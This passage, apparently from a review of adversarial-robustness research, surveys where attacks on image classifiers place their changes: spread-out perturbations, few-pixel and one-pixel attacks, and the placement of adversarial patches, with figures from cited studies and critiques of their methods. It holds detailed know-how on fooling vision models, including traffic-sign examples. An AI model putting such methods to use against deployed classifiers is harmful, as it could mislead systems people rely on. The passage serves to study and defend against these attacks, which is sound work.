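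The paper is a preprint. Its main tests use only 50 steps and one starting point per image, so longer searches might narrow the differences. The guided perturbations are also easier to see. On CIFAR-10, their largest single change averages 17/255, versus 11/255 to 12/255 for the matched attacks, and structural similarity to the original image, on a standard index, is 0.95 rather than 0.98.

A more important limit is that a specialised ℓ1 attack does much better than the guided attack. Shirian and Vadaei adapted Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD to the same budget and caps and ran it on one model per dataset. It succeeded on 32.6% of CIFAR-10 images (against 18.0% for the guided attack), 49.2% of CIFAR-100 images (against 32.5%) and 69.0% of ImageNet images (against 36.0%). The gains in the main table therefore show how much general-purpose attacks lose by spreading their changes too evenly, not the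 most an attacker can gain from placement.

### Where unrestricted attacks put their changes

The linear model predicts that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget change the whole image, while those with an ℓ2 budget change the sensitive parts more than the rest. Published measurements match this prediction only loosely.

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, averaged the positions of the changes made by several attacks on ImageNet photographs and compared them with the positions of the main objects. They conclude that most attacks search the entire image regardless of where the object is, especially those whose norm barely limits how many pixels change. They support this with heat maps but give no numbers. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes nearly every coordinate by the same amount by design, so its even spread is not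 evidence about what the network is sensitive to.

*On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that successful ℓ2 perturbations lie mainly in the centre of the image, while ℓ∞ perturbations are spread more evenly, with irregularities at the outermost pixels. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the gradient attack APGD made larger changes at the border and the Square Attack made much smaller ones, so the attack method also affects where the changes fall.

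*FineFool* (2018) describes gradient-based perturbations as concentrated near the object, particularly along its outline, which contradicts the idea that attacks ignore the object. However, this description is a judgement made by eye from magnified examples.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports measurements that fall between the two views. On 100 ImageNet classes, an attack that penalises ℓ2 length put 1.16 times as much perturbation on the foreground as on the background. The ratio was 1.06 for an attack that penalises a learned measure of visual difference. These ratios compare totals, so they depend on how much of the image the object fills. If the object fills a third of the image, a ratio of 1.16 means the average foreground pixel changes 2.3 times as much as the average background pixel.

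The effect of the changes in a region also depends on more than their size. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes a test that computed a perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part inside or only the part outside the object's bounding box. The AlexNet network's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the outside part than with the inside part. In the experiment described earlier, Menn and colleagues got a similar result when they cut averaged perturbations along the object's outline. But a perturbation designed for the whole image may rely on its object part, so testing how well background changes alone can fool a classifier requires a new attack restricted to the background.

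### Confining a spread-out perturbation to a region

In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) computed new perturbations for three kinds of region with almost the same number of pixels: a central square, a frame around the edge, and randomly scattered pixels. They attacked ImageNet photographs with sign-gradient steps of about 1/255 and measured the perturbations that also fooled a second network. The table gives their mean ℓ2 length, averaged here over the six pairings of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

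| Region | 17% of pixels | 28% of pixels | 45% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre square | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Random pixels | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Outer frame | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

When limited to 17% of the pixels, a perturbation in the frame had to be about 55% longer than one in the centre to fool the classifier. The difference shrank to about 19% at 45% of the pixels, where the frame is 58 pixels wide and reaches well into the picture. Perturbations of random pixels, which include some from the centre, needed a length in between. The centre presumably matters because photographers tend to put the object there, though Ozbulak and colleagues didn't locate the objects.

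The same attack on the whole image needed a length of 5.8, more than in the small centre square. A thorough ℓ2 search could not produce this result, because an attack on the whole image can also use every perturbation of the centre. But sign steps change each permitted coordinate by the same amount, so on the whole image they add length by changing coordinates that have little effect. The averages also exclude the roughly one quarter of perturbations that no longer fooled the second network after confinement, so harder images may have dropped out. Confinement to any of the regions raised the largest single change (the ℓ∞ size) on average, from about 0.05 for the whole image to 0.10 in the small centre square and 0.15 in the narrow frame, but 43% of the confined perturbations had a smaller ℓ∞ size than their whole-image counterparts.

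In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to choose the region to perturb in each image. This method uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to estimate which parts of an image raise a class's score. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, blanking everything outside the region lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, while blanking the region lowered it by at least 60.

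They then confined a gradient attack to this region, with larger changes where the map was stronger. On CIFAR-10, this attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.9% of images with a mean ℓ2 length of 0.40. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for short perturbations over the whole image, succeeded on 97.4% with a length of 0.49. On ImageNet, the regional attack's perturbations were smaller than Carlini–Wagner's in the ℓ1 norm (168 against 299) but larger in the ℓ2 norm (1.33 against 1.13).

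These results are limited evidence about the effect of position. The regional perturbations changed an average of 2,333 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, or 76%, so the region covered most of the image. The two attacks also differ in their loss functions and search methods, and Qian and colleagues didn't run their own attack on other regions of equal size. They found that shrinking the region hardly affected the success rate, but they plot only the number of changed coordinates, and the remaining changes may have grown to compensate.

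An attack can also succeed without changing the object. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports a query-based attack that changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box. It fooled three ImageNet networks on 90.1%, 93.8% and 94.7% of images, though it needed more queries and succeeded less often than an attack on the whole image. In a much smaller test, *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) used gradients to change only the background of nine photographs. The correct class was no longer among Inception v3's top ten predictions for any of them.

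The background gives an attacker thousands of coordinates, and many weak effects can add up to a wrong answer. An attacker who can change only a few pixels can't do this, so their position matters far more. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that the success of such attacks fell by more than 50% on average when they were restricted to the background, but by 3% to 7% when restricted to the foreground.

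## Changing only a few pixels

If the score is linear, an attacker with an ℓ0 budget of k coordinates can rank the coordinates by how much each could lower the margin and change the top k. In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on its new colour and on which other pixels have changed, so a ranking made on the clean image can soon be wrong. The only certain method is to try every set of pixels. A 32×32 image has 1,024 sets of one pixel, about 9 trillion sets of five and about 5 × 10^41 sets of 20, and the attacker would have to try each set with many colours.

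Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest set of pixels that can fool a classifier is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the images grow. Practical attacks therefore approximate the smallest set. The number of pixels a successful attack changes is an upper limit on the true minimum, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no small set exists.

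### How attacks search for the pixels

Attacks shorten the search in four main ways:

- They can rank the coordinates once by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributes to the model's answer, and then optimise only the values of the top k.
- They can select greedily, changing the most promising pixels and then recalculating before choosing more. *AutoAdversary* (2022) describes an attack called GreedyFool that also drops pixels that turn out to be unnecessary. The ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack works backwards, starting from an ℓ2 perturbation and ruling out the least important pixels a few at a time.
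- They can relax the problem by replacing the count of changed coordinates with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce.
- They can search at random, swapping some of the changed pixels for others and keeping the swaps that help.

The σ-zero attack relaxes the count of changed coordinates into a smooth function. It counts a change of δ as δ²/(δ² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. Used alone, this function leads to tiny changes in every coordinate, so after each step the attack cancels all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold when the image is already misclassified and lowers it when it isn't. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar smooth count for single coordinates, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

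The best-known random search is *Sparse-RS* (2020). It needs no gradients, which suits the discrete choice of which pixels to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows with a calculation why such a simple method can work. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attack, the attacker may change 20, and changing any 10 of the helpful ones is enough to fool the classifier. Drawing a new random set each time succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries, while swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only improvements succeeds in about 300 steps.

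The calculation assumes that the effects of the pixels add up. In the paper's tests on 17 networks, they nearly did, at least for pairs. The effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other. This may be why searches often succeed even though the problem is intractable in the worst case.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested attacks that change only one pixel. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and each pixel can take 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. They searched these with differential evolution, which needs only the model's class probabilities. The search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour. In each round, it combines three other candidates to make a new one for comparison with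 each existing candidate, and keeps the better of the two. A full search takes 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries to the model.

The table shows how often this attack changed the answers of three convolutional networks. For comparison, the middle column gives the results of trying random colours at random positions.

| Network | Kaggle CIFAR-10, evolution | Kaggle CIFAR-10, random search | Original CIFAR-10, evolution |
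|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The high figures come from a version of the test set released by Kaggle, a competition website, in which many images are blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. Su and colleagues also included images that the networks had misclassified, and counted a change from the network's first answer as a success. On the original test set, they used only correctly classified images, so 23% to 35% is the fairer estimate. On 150 ImageNet photographs, changing one pixel fooled AlexNet 16% of the time.

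The random search shows that, for two of the networks, it is fairly easy to find a pixel that fools the classifier when changed. It's unclear how fair the comparison between the two methods is, because the paper reports 100 random attempts per image but also says both methods used the same number of evaluations.

Su and colleagues suggest that the accumulation of many small changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe, might not be needed to explain why networks are so easy to fool. But a one-pixel change can have a large ℓ2 length. On the Kaggle images, the average change was 123 to 145 steps per colour on the 0–255 scale, which gives an ℓ2 length of at least 0.84 to 0.98. In Qian and colleagues' test, the Carlini–Wagner attack almost always fooled a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an average length of 0.49. The networks differ, but a spread-out perturbation is evidently far more effective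 at the same ℓ2 length.

### Moving the same change to another pixel

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the pixel's position matters. They ran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It fooled LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on 2,934 of them and a ResNet on 1,638. For each success, they applied the same change to a random pixel of the original image, and separately to one of the eight pixels next to the successful one. They tried each once per image, with no further search.

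| Position of the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel found by the attack | 59% | 33% |
| Random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight neighbours | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The first row is a share of all 5,000 images, while the other two apparently count only images on which the original attack worked. Changing a neighbouring pixel was therefore about seven times as likely to fool LeNet as changing a random one, and about ten times as likely to fool the ResNet.

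Vargas and Su explain this by the receptive fields of the network's units. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its output. A 3×3 filter covers a given pixel at nine of its positions, and six of those also cover the pixel beside it. Units in later layers have larger receptive fields, so two neighbouring pixels affect almost the same set of units. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are certain receptive fields, not individual pixels. They cite the similar neighbour rates of two very different networks as support.

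The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of an object, which could make them similarly sensitive even in a network without convolution. Vargas and Su didn't test such a network, and they moved the changes only to a neighbouring pixel or a random position. Two pixels that share a receptive field also aren't interchangeable, because the filter multiplies them by different weights, and about two thirds of the changes stopped working when moved by a single pixel.

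They also traced how the change spreads through the ResNet. A successful change typically grew from layer to layer until it affected a large part of the last layer. Many failed changes spread just as strongly, so reaching the last layer is not enough to change the answer. One failed change reduced the network's confidence in the right answer from 99% to 52%, while another that spread in much the same way reduced it only from 100% to 99%. Failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the image than successful ones.

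The test probably overstates the importance of position, because the attack chose the colour to suit the original pixel. A random pixel might have worked with a different colour. The same change can also end up smaller at another pixel, since a pixel that is already bright can't become much brighter. This problem affects random pixels more than neighbouring ones, which usually have colours similar to the original pixel's.

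### Coordinates with high, random and low attribution

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, let the attacker choose new values for each set of positions. They scored every coordinate of an ImageNet image with integrated gradients. This method moves from a baseline image to the real one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the coordinate's total change. They then attacked a ResNet-34 through the coordinates with the highest scores, through random ones and through those with the lowest. (The paper calls them pixels, but each is one colour value.)

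Their LP-BFGS attack optimises the values using an estimate of how the gradient changes, which is practical when few coordinates vary. They also tried a single gradient step that moves each coordinate to one end of its range. The table shows success rates for the best version of LP-BFGS and for the single step.

| Coordinates changed | Optimised: highest | Optimised: random | Optimised: lowest | One step: highest | One step: random | One step: lowest |
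|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (0.02% of the input) | 24.5% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 400 (0.2%) | 89.3% | 63.8% | 39.4% | 44.2% | 24.5% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 (0.51%) | 97.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 39.3% | 21.9% |

Choosing coordinates by attribution instead of at random makes the optimised attack 2.7 times as successful when it changes 40 coordinates, but raises its success rate by only 2.9 percentage points when it changes 1,000.

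A linear score helps explain why the gap closes. If the weights follow a bell curve, the 40 strongest of 196,608 coordinates have about five times the average weight and the 1,000 strongest have about four times, so the advantage per coordinate shrinks only a little. But 1,000 random coordinates have 25 times the combined effect of 40 random ones, and about five times that of the 40 strongest, which is enough to fool the network on most images. Once both success rates are near 100%, better positions can't add much. Random coordinates still fail more than twice as often as the best-ranked ones, on 5.3% of images compared with 2.4%.

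The comparison is confounded because the attack optimises the values again for each set of coordinates, so good values can make up for poor positions. On the same sets, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 96.2% of images with the 1,000 highest-ranked coordinates and on 93.2% with 1,000 random coordinates, but the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 1.86 for the highest-ranked coordinates and 3.64 for the random ones. The sets are equal only in the number of coordinates, so the gap in success rates would presumably be wider at equal length.

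The one-step attack is less able to compensate for poor positions through optimisation. At 1,000 coordinates, random positions score almost 20 points lower than the highest-ranked ones, although their perturbations are slightly longer (18.1 against 17.8). This attack still chooses the direction of each change to suit its position, so the rule stays the same across positions but the values can differ. Only Vargas and Su moved identical values between positions. Their method exaggerates the effect of position, while optimising again for each set of positions hides some of it, so the true effect probably lies between the two results.

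The lowest-ranked coordinates may also be a poor example of bad positions. If the baseline is a black image, a common choice, integrated gradients give a black pixel a score of zero even when brightening it would strongly affect the network. In the one-step test with 40 coordinates, about seven of the lowest-ranked didn't change, compared with almost none of the highest-ranked. The unchanged coordinates were presumably already at the end of their range, so the lowest-ranked set seems to contain many very dark or very bright values.

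### How many pixels the strongest attacks need

The standard test for few-pixel attacks is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks with Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents a single attack, GRS, that was at most one percentage point weaker than sparse-AutoAttack in 17 of 18 main tests and significantly stronger in eight. GRS works like Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to propose pixels to swap and their new colours. It keeps a swap only if the true loss improves.

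The table shows how many CIFAR-10 test images four ResNet-18-type networks still classify correctly under a close variant of GRS.

| Training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, few pixels | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

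Five pixels are 0.5% of the image. An attack must change about four times as many pixels to lower accuracy to a similar level if the network was trained against spread-out perturbations. Training against few-pixel attacks helps much more.

On ImageNet, changing 50 of 50,176 pixels reduced accuracy to 3.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 4.0% to 7.7% for three adversarially trained convolutional networks, and 26.4% for XCiT-S12, an adversarially trained transformer. Changing 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 17.2% for the ResNet-50, 10.5% to 20.3% for the three convolutional networks, and 44.6% for XCiT-S12.

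The σ-zero results count colour values instead of pixels. The median number the attack had to change was between 11 and 32 for four robust CIFAR-10 models. On ImageNet, it was 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 3, 13 and 23 for three robust models. These medians include images that were misclassified from the start, which count as zero, and adversarially trained models usually make more such errors. The median of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the robust model is easier to fool than the ordinary one.

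### Choosing positions and choosing colours

The gradient is a poor guide to which pixel an attack should add next. Almost 1,000 steps into a search, the GRS study compared the gain that the gradient predicted for each new pixel with the true gain. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was only 0.11 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and zero on the ordinary model. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but these attacks move a pixel to the end of its range. On one ImageNet model, the pixels with the highest predicted gains raised the margin on average, when the attack needs to lower it. The measurements cover only images that had resisted the search until then, so the gradient may be more useful on easier ones.

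The gradient was more useful for choosing colours than for choosing pixels. On the nine robust models, it identified the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel in 26% to 36% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. The ablations, which remove one part of the attack at a time, support this. On five CIFAR-10 models, replacing the gradient's choice of pixels with random suggestions left 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images correctly classified, while replacing its choice of colours left 0.9 to 2.5 points more.

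Position can still matter despite these small losses, because the attack selects positions by testing up to 10,000 swaps and rejecting the bad ones. When GRS accepted every swap, accuracy under attack was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher.

Ranking the pixels only once also works badly. GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack, sets the order from gradients on the clean image. Limited to its five top-ranked pixels, it left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 6.0% for GRS. The attacks differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the highest-ranked coordinates in the LP-BFGS test were also far from the best set. If so, that test understates how much an attacker can gain from position.

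Poorly chosen pixel positions can also undermine adversarial training. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against few-pixel attacks, then tested them with sparse-AutoAttack, which could change up to 20 pixels. A network trained against a 20-step attack kept 36.2% accuracy, while one trained against a single-step attack kept 0%.

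To find out why, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations to different strengths without moving them. For a network trained with a budget of 20 pixels, accuracy never fell below 69.1%, and at full strength it was 90.4%, higher than the 77.5% on clean images. Networks trained with 40 and 120 pixels fell as low as 63.1% and 24.5%, only 7 and 8 points below their accuracy on clean images. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels and the network learned to cope only with those. Scaling doesn't test other colours at the same pixels, so it can't fully separate the two explanations. But they also found that sparse-AutoAttack's perturbations differed from the one-step ones at many pixels, which supports their conclusion.

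## Where a patch is placed

An attacker only has to choose one position for a patch, so they can try every possible position. A 50×50 patch fits into a 224×224 image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 places. Interpreting the results is harder, because moving the patch also changes which part of the image it hides.

### Separating covering, pattern and position

A patch can cause an error by covering something the classifier needs, such as a dog's face. Its pattern can also lower the true class's score or raise another's, as any optimised perturbation does. Its position determines what it covers, which of the network's features its pattern affects, and what surrounds it.

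A plain grey patch, or one with random pixel values, measures the effect of covering, and an optimised patch of the same size in the same place shows what the pattern adds. To isolate position, one has to move both patches and compare how much each gains. Suppose they fool a classifier at these rates:

| Patch | On the object | On the background |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 20% | 5% |
| Optimised | 60% | 45% |

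Placing the patch on the object raises the misclassification rate by 15 percentage points, whether the patch is optimised or grey. Covering the object could therefore explain the whole increase. The optimised pattern adds 40 points over grey in both positions. These differences only approximate the separate effects of covering and pattern, because a grey square also introduces edges and some images would be misclassified through either effect alone.

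An attack can consist only of covering part of the image. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) describes an earlier method by Fawzi and Frossard that used single-colour rectangles and optimised only their shape and position.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, compared optimised patches with random ones on 127 networks. They made ten patches of 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and optimised each against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together to produce one chosen answer, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They then placed the patches at random on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The optimised patches caused more errors than the random ones, so covering part of the image can't fully explain their effect.

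The table shows how often the optimised patches produced the chosen answer and how far they lowered accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy with patch | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

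On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the patches lowered accuracy by 15 points but almost never made the model predict the target class. Most of the added errors may have occurred because the patches covered part of the image, though a patch's pattern can also cause the model to predict a wrong class other than the target. Pintor and colleagues made the patches to produce the target class, so a study that counts every error as a success measures something quite different.

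### PatchMap's search of every position

Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used these patches to build PatchMap, a dataset of a network's predictions with a patch placed at each point of a dense grid. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and counted any wrong prediction as a success. They did not test a grey or random patch on the same grid.

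In the preprint, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) describe a sweep of all ten patches over 50,000 validation images. In the journal version, the main sweep covers 2,000 images and only two patches, with the targets "plate" and "electric guitar". That version reports all ten patches only in a preliminary test on 50 images, from which the researchers chose the two that did best. The results are therefore probably stronger than a typical patch from the set would produce.

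They tested each patch at 50×50 pixels and shrunk to 25×25 and 10×10, placing its centre at points two pixels apart. The full grid has 112 × 112 = 12,544 centres, which gives 150.5 million placements across all images, patches and sizes. Excluding placements that would extend past the image edge leaves about 118 million, close to the 110 million reported elsewhere in the paper.

Most vulnerable positions were on the object, especially on distinctive parts such as a dog's head, but large parts of an object were often less vulnerable. The patches also differed in how much they depended on position. When a patch had to work at up to about 40% of positions, the guitar patch fooled the network on more images than the plate patch did. When it had to work at more positions than that, the plate patch did better.

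Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, to find a good position without querying the classifier. The network estimates what kind of object each pixel belongs to. They slid the patch over the image and chose the place where the pixels under it were least likely to be background. The table compares this rule with random placement, with four preset positions near the centre and with the best position in the sweep.

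| Patch on ResNet-50 | Preset | Random | Guided by segmentation | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50×50 | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate, 25×25 | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Guitar, 50×50 | 27% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Guitar, 25×25 | 16% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

The last column shows the share of images on which at least one position caused an error. Even at 10×10 pixels, the two patches reached 69% and 71%. (The abstract gives the size of such a patch as 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.) These figures are high because they reflect the most harmful of thousands of positions for each image. A harmful position usually exists, but finding it takes many queries or some other source of information about the model.

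The 84% and 94% figures also warrant some caution, because the journal version gives the same two figures for the preliminary test on 50 images and for the full sweep, which would be a surprising coincidence.

The paper reports that placing patches by segmentation raises success by an average of 8 points over random placement and by 13 points over the preset positions. But in its own table, which covers 31 combinations of patch, size and network, the average gain is 4.0 points over random placement and 8.5 over the preset positions. No gain over random placement exceeds 7 points. The preset positions are a weak baseline, since they did worse than random ones in 30 of the 31 cases.

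Segmentation therefore helps consistently but finds few of the best positions. For the large plate patch on ResNet-50, it gains 7 of the 45 points between random placement and the best position, and for the small one only 2 of 60. The segmentation network locates objects, but it doesn't identify which part of an object the classifier relies on. It was also trained on only 20 object categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

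### When random placement is almost as good

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues concluded in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) that attackers need not worry much about placement. They mainly studied semi-transparent patches but used opaque ones to test placement. They optimised a patch for each of 100 target classes on a ResNet-50 and counted a success only when the network classified the image as the target class.

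They used gradients to map how strongly each part of an image affects the prediction, then placed patches at the most salient position, the least salient one or a random one. They did this both when optimising a patch and when testing it. Some target classes were much easier to produce than others, so the table gives averages for 15 classes from the middle of the difficulty ranking and for the 15 hardest.

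| Target classes | Position in training | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Middle 15 | Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middle 15 | Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Hardest 15 | Most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | Random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | Least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

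A patch trained at random positions succeeded more often at the most salient positions than at random ones. The difference was 1.2 points for the 15 easiest classes (96.0% against 94.8%), 5.6 for the middle group and 7.8 for the hardest classes. Fendley and colleagues describe this advantage as slight and not statistically significant, which the result for the easiest classes supports. In the middle group, however, success rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of only 3 to 5 points, so a difference of 5.6 in the average of 15 classes is unlikely to be chance.

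Placement matters more for weak patches, unless they are too weak to work anywhere. Suppose a pattern raises the target's score by 6 relative to the true class, and covering the object adds another 1. If the true class leads by 5, the patch works anywhere. If it leads by 6.5, the patch works only on the object, and if it leads by 8, it works nowhere. A very strong pattern works anywhere on most images, so its position rarely decides the outcome.

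Pintor and colleagues also trained their patches over many positions, so training that way doesn't explain why the two studies seem to disagree. At each step, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. Those shifts cover about 61% of the places where a 50×50 patch fits and leave out only those near the edges.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the same kinds of placement are compared. Choosing one position by a general rule instead of at random gained 2 to 7 points in PatchMap and about 1 to 8 points in the study by Fendley and colleagues. PatchMap's much larger effects come from trying thousands of positions on each image, which Fendley and colleagues didn't do.

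The remaining differences are hard to separate. PatchMap counts any error, including those caused by covering the object, which depend on position. It also tested its patches on a ResNet-50 that wasn't used to make them, whereas Fendley and colleagues optimised and tested theirs on the same network. Retesting PatchMap's placements while counting only predictions of the target class, and adding a grey patch for comparison, would show how much each difference contributes.

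Patches trained at the least salient positions worked best when placed there, with success rates close to those of patches trained and tested at the most salient positions. An attacker who knows roughly where a patch will go can therefore gain more by training it for that kind of position than by moving a general-purpose patch to a more salient one.

### Learning the pattern and the position together

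Gradient descent is hard to use for choosing a patch's position. If a patch moves by a thousandth of a pixel, it still covers the same pixels, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient with respect to position is zero.

In *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) sampled patch positions and rotations from a normal distribution. After each round, they shifted the distribution towards samples with a lower loss. At the same time, they trained a generator, a network that produces images, to make patches that looked like moths and made the classifier give a chosen answer. For comparison, they trained a second kind of generator on randomly placed patches, so that its patches would work anywhere.

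One experiment compared a method that learns where to place moth patches with one that doesn't. It used Inception v3 and 50 combinations of a photograph and a target class. A combination counted as solved if the method produced 100 adversarial examples within 50,000 training steps. With patches of 32×32 pixels, which cover about 1% of the image, the method that learns positions solved 5 combinations and the other solved none. With patches of 128×128 pixels, which cover 18%, the method that learns positions solved 49.

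Learning the positions also saved time. Making a classifier classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" with a 128×128 moth took 753 steps and about 6 minutes with learned positions, and 5,340 steps and about an hour without them. Neither method succeeded with 32×32 moths on the stop sign.

The learned positions tended to be near the regions that Grad-CAM identified as most important for the original class. Moving these moths elsewhere usually made them ineffective, while moths trained for random positions worked in more places. Comparing the moths with learned positions to those trained for random positions doesn't isolate the value of a good position, because only the latter had to work everywhere. A fairer baseline would be a moth optimised for one randomly chosen position.

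Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used a simpler search. After each gradient step on the patch's pixel values, they tried moving it two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept whichever move raised the loss most. Their patches covered 8×8 pixels of a 32×32 image and had to stay outside the central 10×10 square. They then used such patches for adversarial training.

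The table shows the share of images that each network got wrong under attack, including any it misclassified before the attack. The "random" attack places each patch at random and leaves it there, while the "moving" attack also searches for a better position. Both try 33 starting points per image.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, moving | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, moving |
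|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Random values, random position | 99.7% | 99.9% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Optimised, fixed position | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Optimised, random position | 60.9% | 63.3% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimised, moving | 39.6% | 45.1% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

The networks in the second row were trained on many images with part of the picture hidden, which makes them an indirect control for the effect of covering. Optimised patches still fooled them on most images, so this training gives little protection against the patch's pattern, especially on CIFAR-10.

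Training with a patch in one fixed place protected the networks poorly against patches elsewhere. On the traffic signs, it worked worse than training on random values at random positions. Rao and colleagues suggest that position may matter more for robustness than content. Content matters too, because with random positions, networks trained on optimised patches did far better than those trained on random values.

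The random attack is stronger than it sounds, because its 33 starts amount to a crude search over positions. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on random positions, moving the patch raised the error rate from 16.8% to 25.7% with three starts of 50 steps each, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% with 33 starts and longer runs.

Moving the patch also takes computing time that an attacker or defender could spend on the pattern. Trying all four directions requires four extra evaluations of the network at each step. When Rao and colleagues limited every training attack to 50 evaluations, the CIFAR-10 network trained on random positions had an error rate of 35.7% under the moving attack, compared with 56.5% for the one trained on patches that moved in all four directions. On the traffic signs, trying one random direction per step during training gave the lowest error rate, 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for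 random placement and 23.2% for all four directions.

Most of the training on patches slightly improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, unlike adversarial training against spread-out perturbations. The ordinary network misclassified 9.7% of the clean images, and the network trained on moving patches misclassified 8.8%. Only training with patches in a fixed position raised the error rate, to 10.1%.

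A search that accepts only improvements can also get stuck at a position that is better than its neighbours but poor overall. Williams and Li therefore accept some worse positions, with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the increase in the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. An increase of 0.1 has a 90% chance of acceptance when T is 1, but less than a 0.01% chance when T is 0.01. Their attack alternates between moving the patch and adjusting a pattern of semi-transparent circles to make the patch resemble what it covers.

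### Choosing a position that hides the patch

A patch may be easy to notice in the position where it best fools the classifier. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) scores each pixel by dividing its importance to the true class, measured with Grad-CAM, by an estimate of how easily people would notice a change there. It places the patch in the window with the highest total score, then optimises the pattern for that position.

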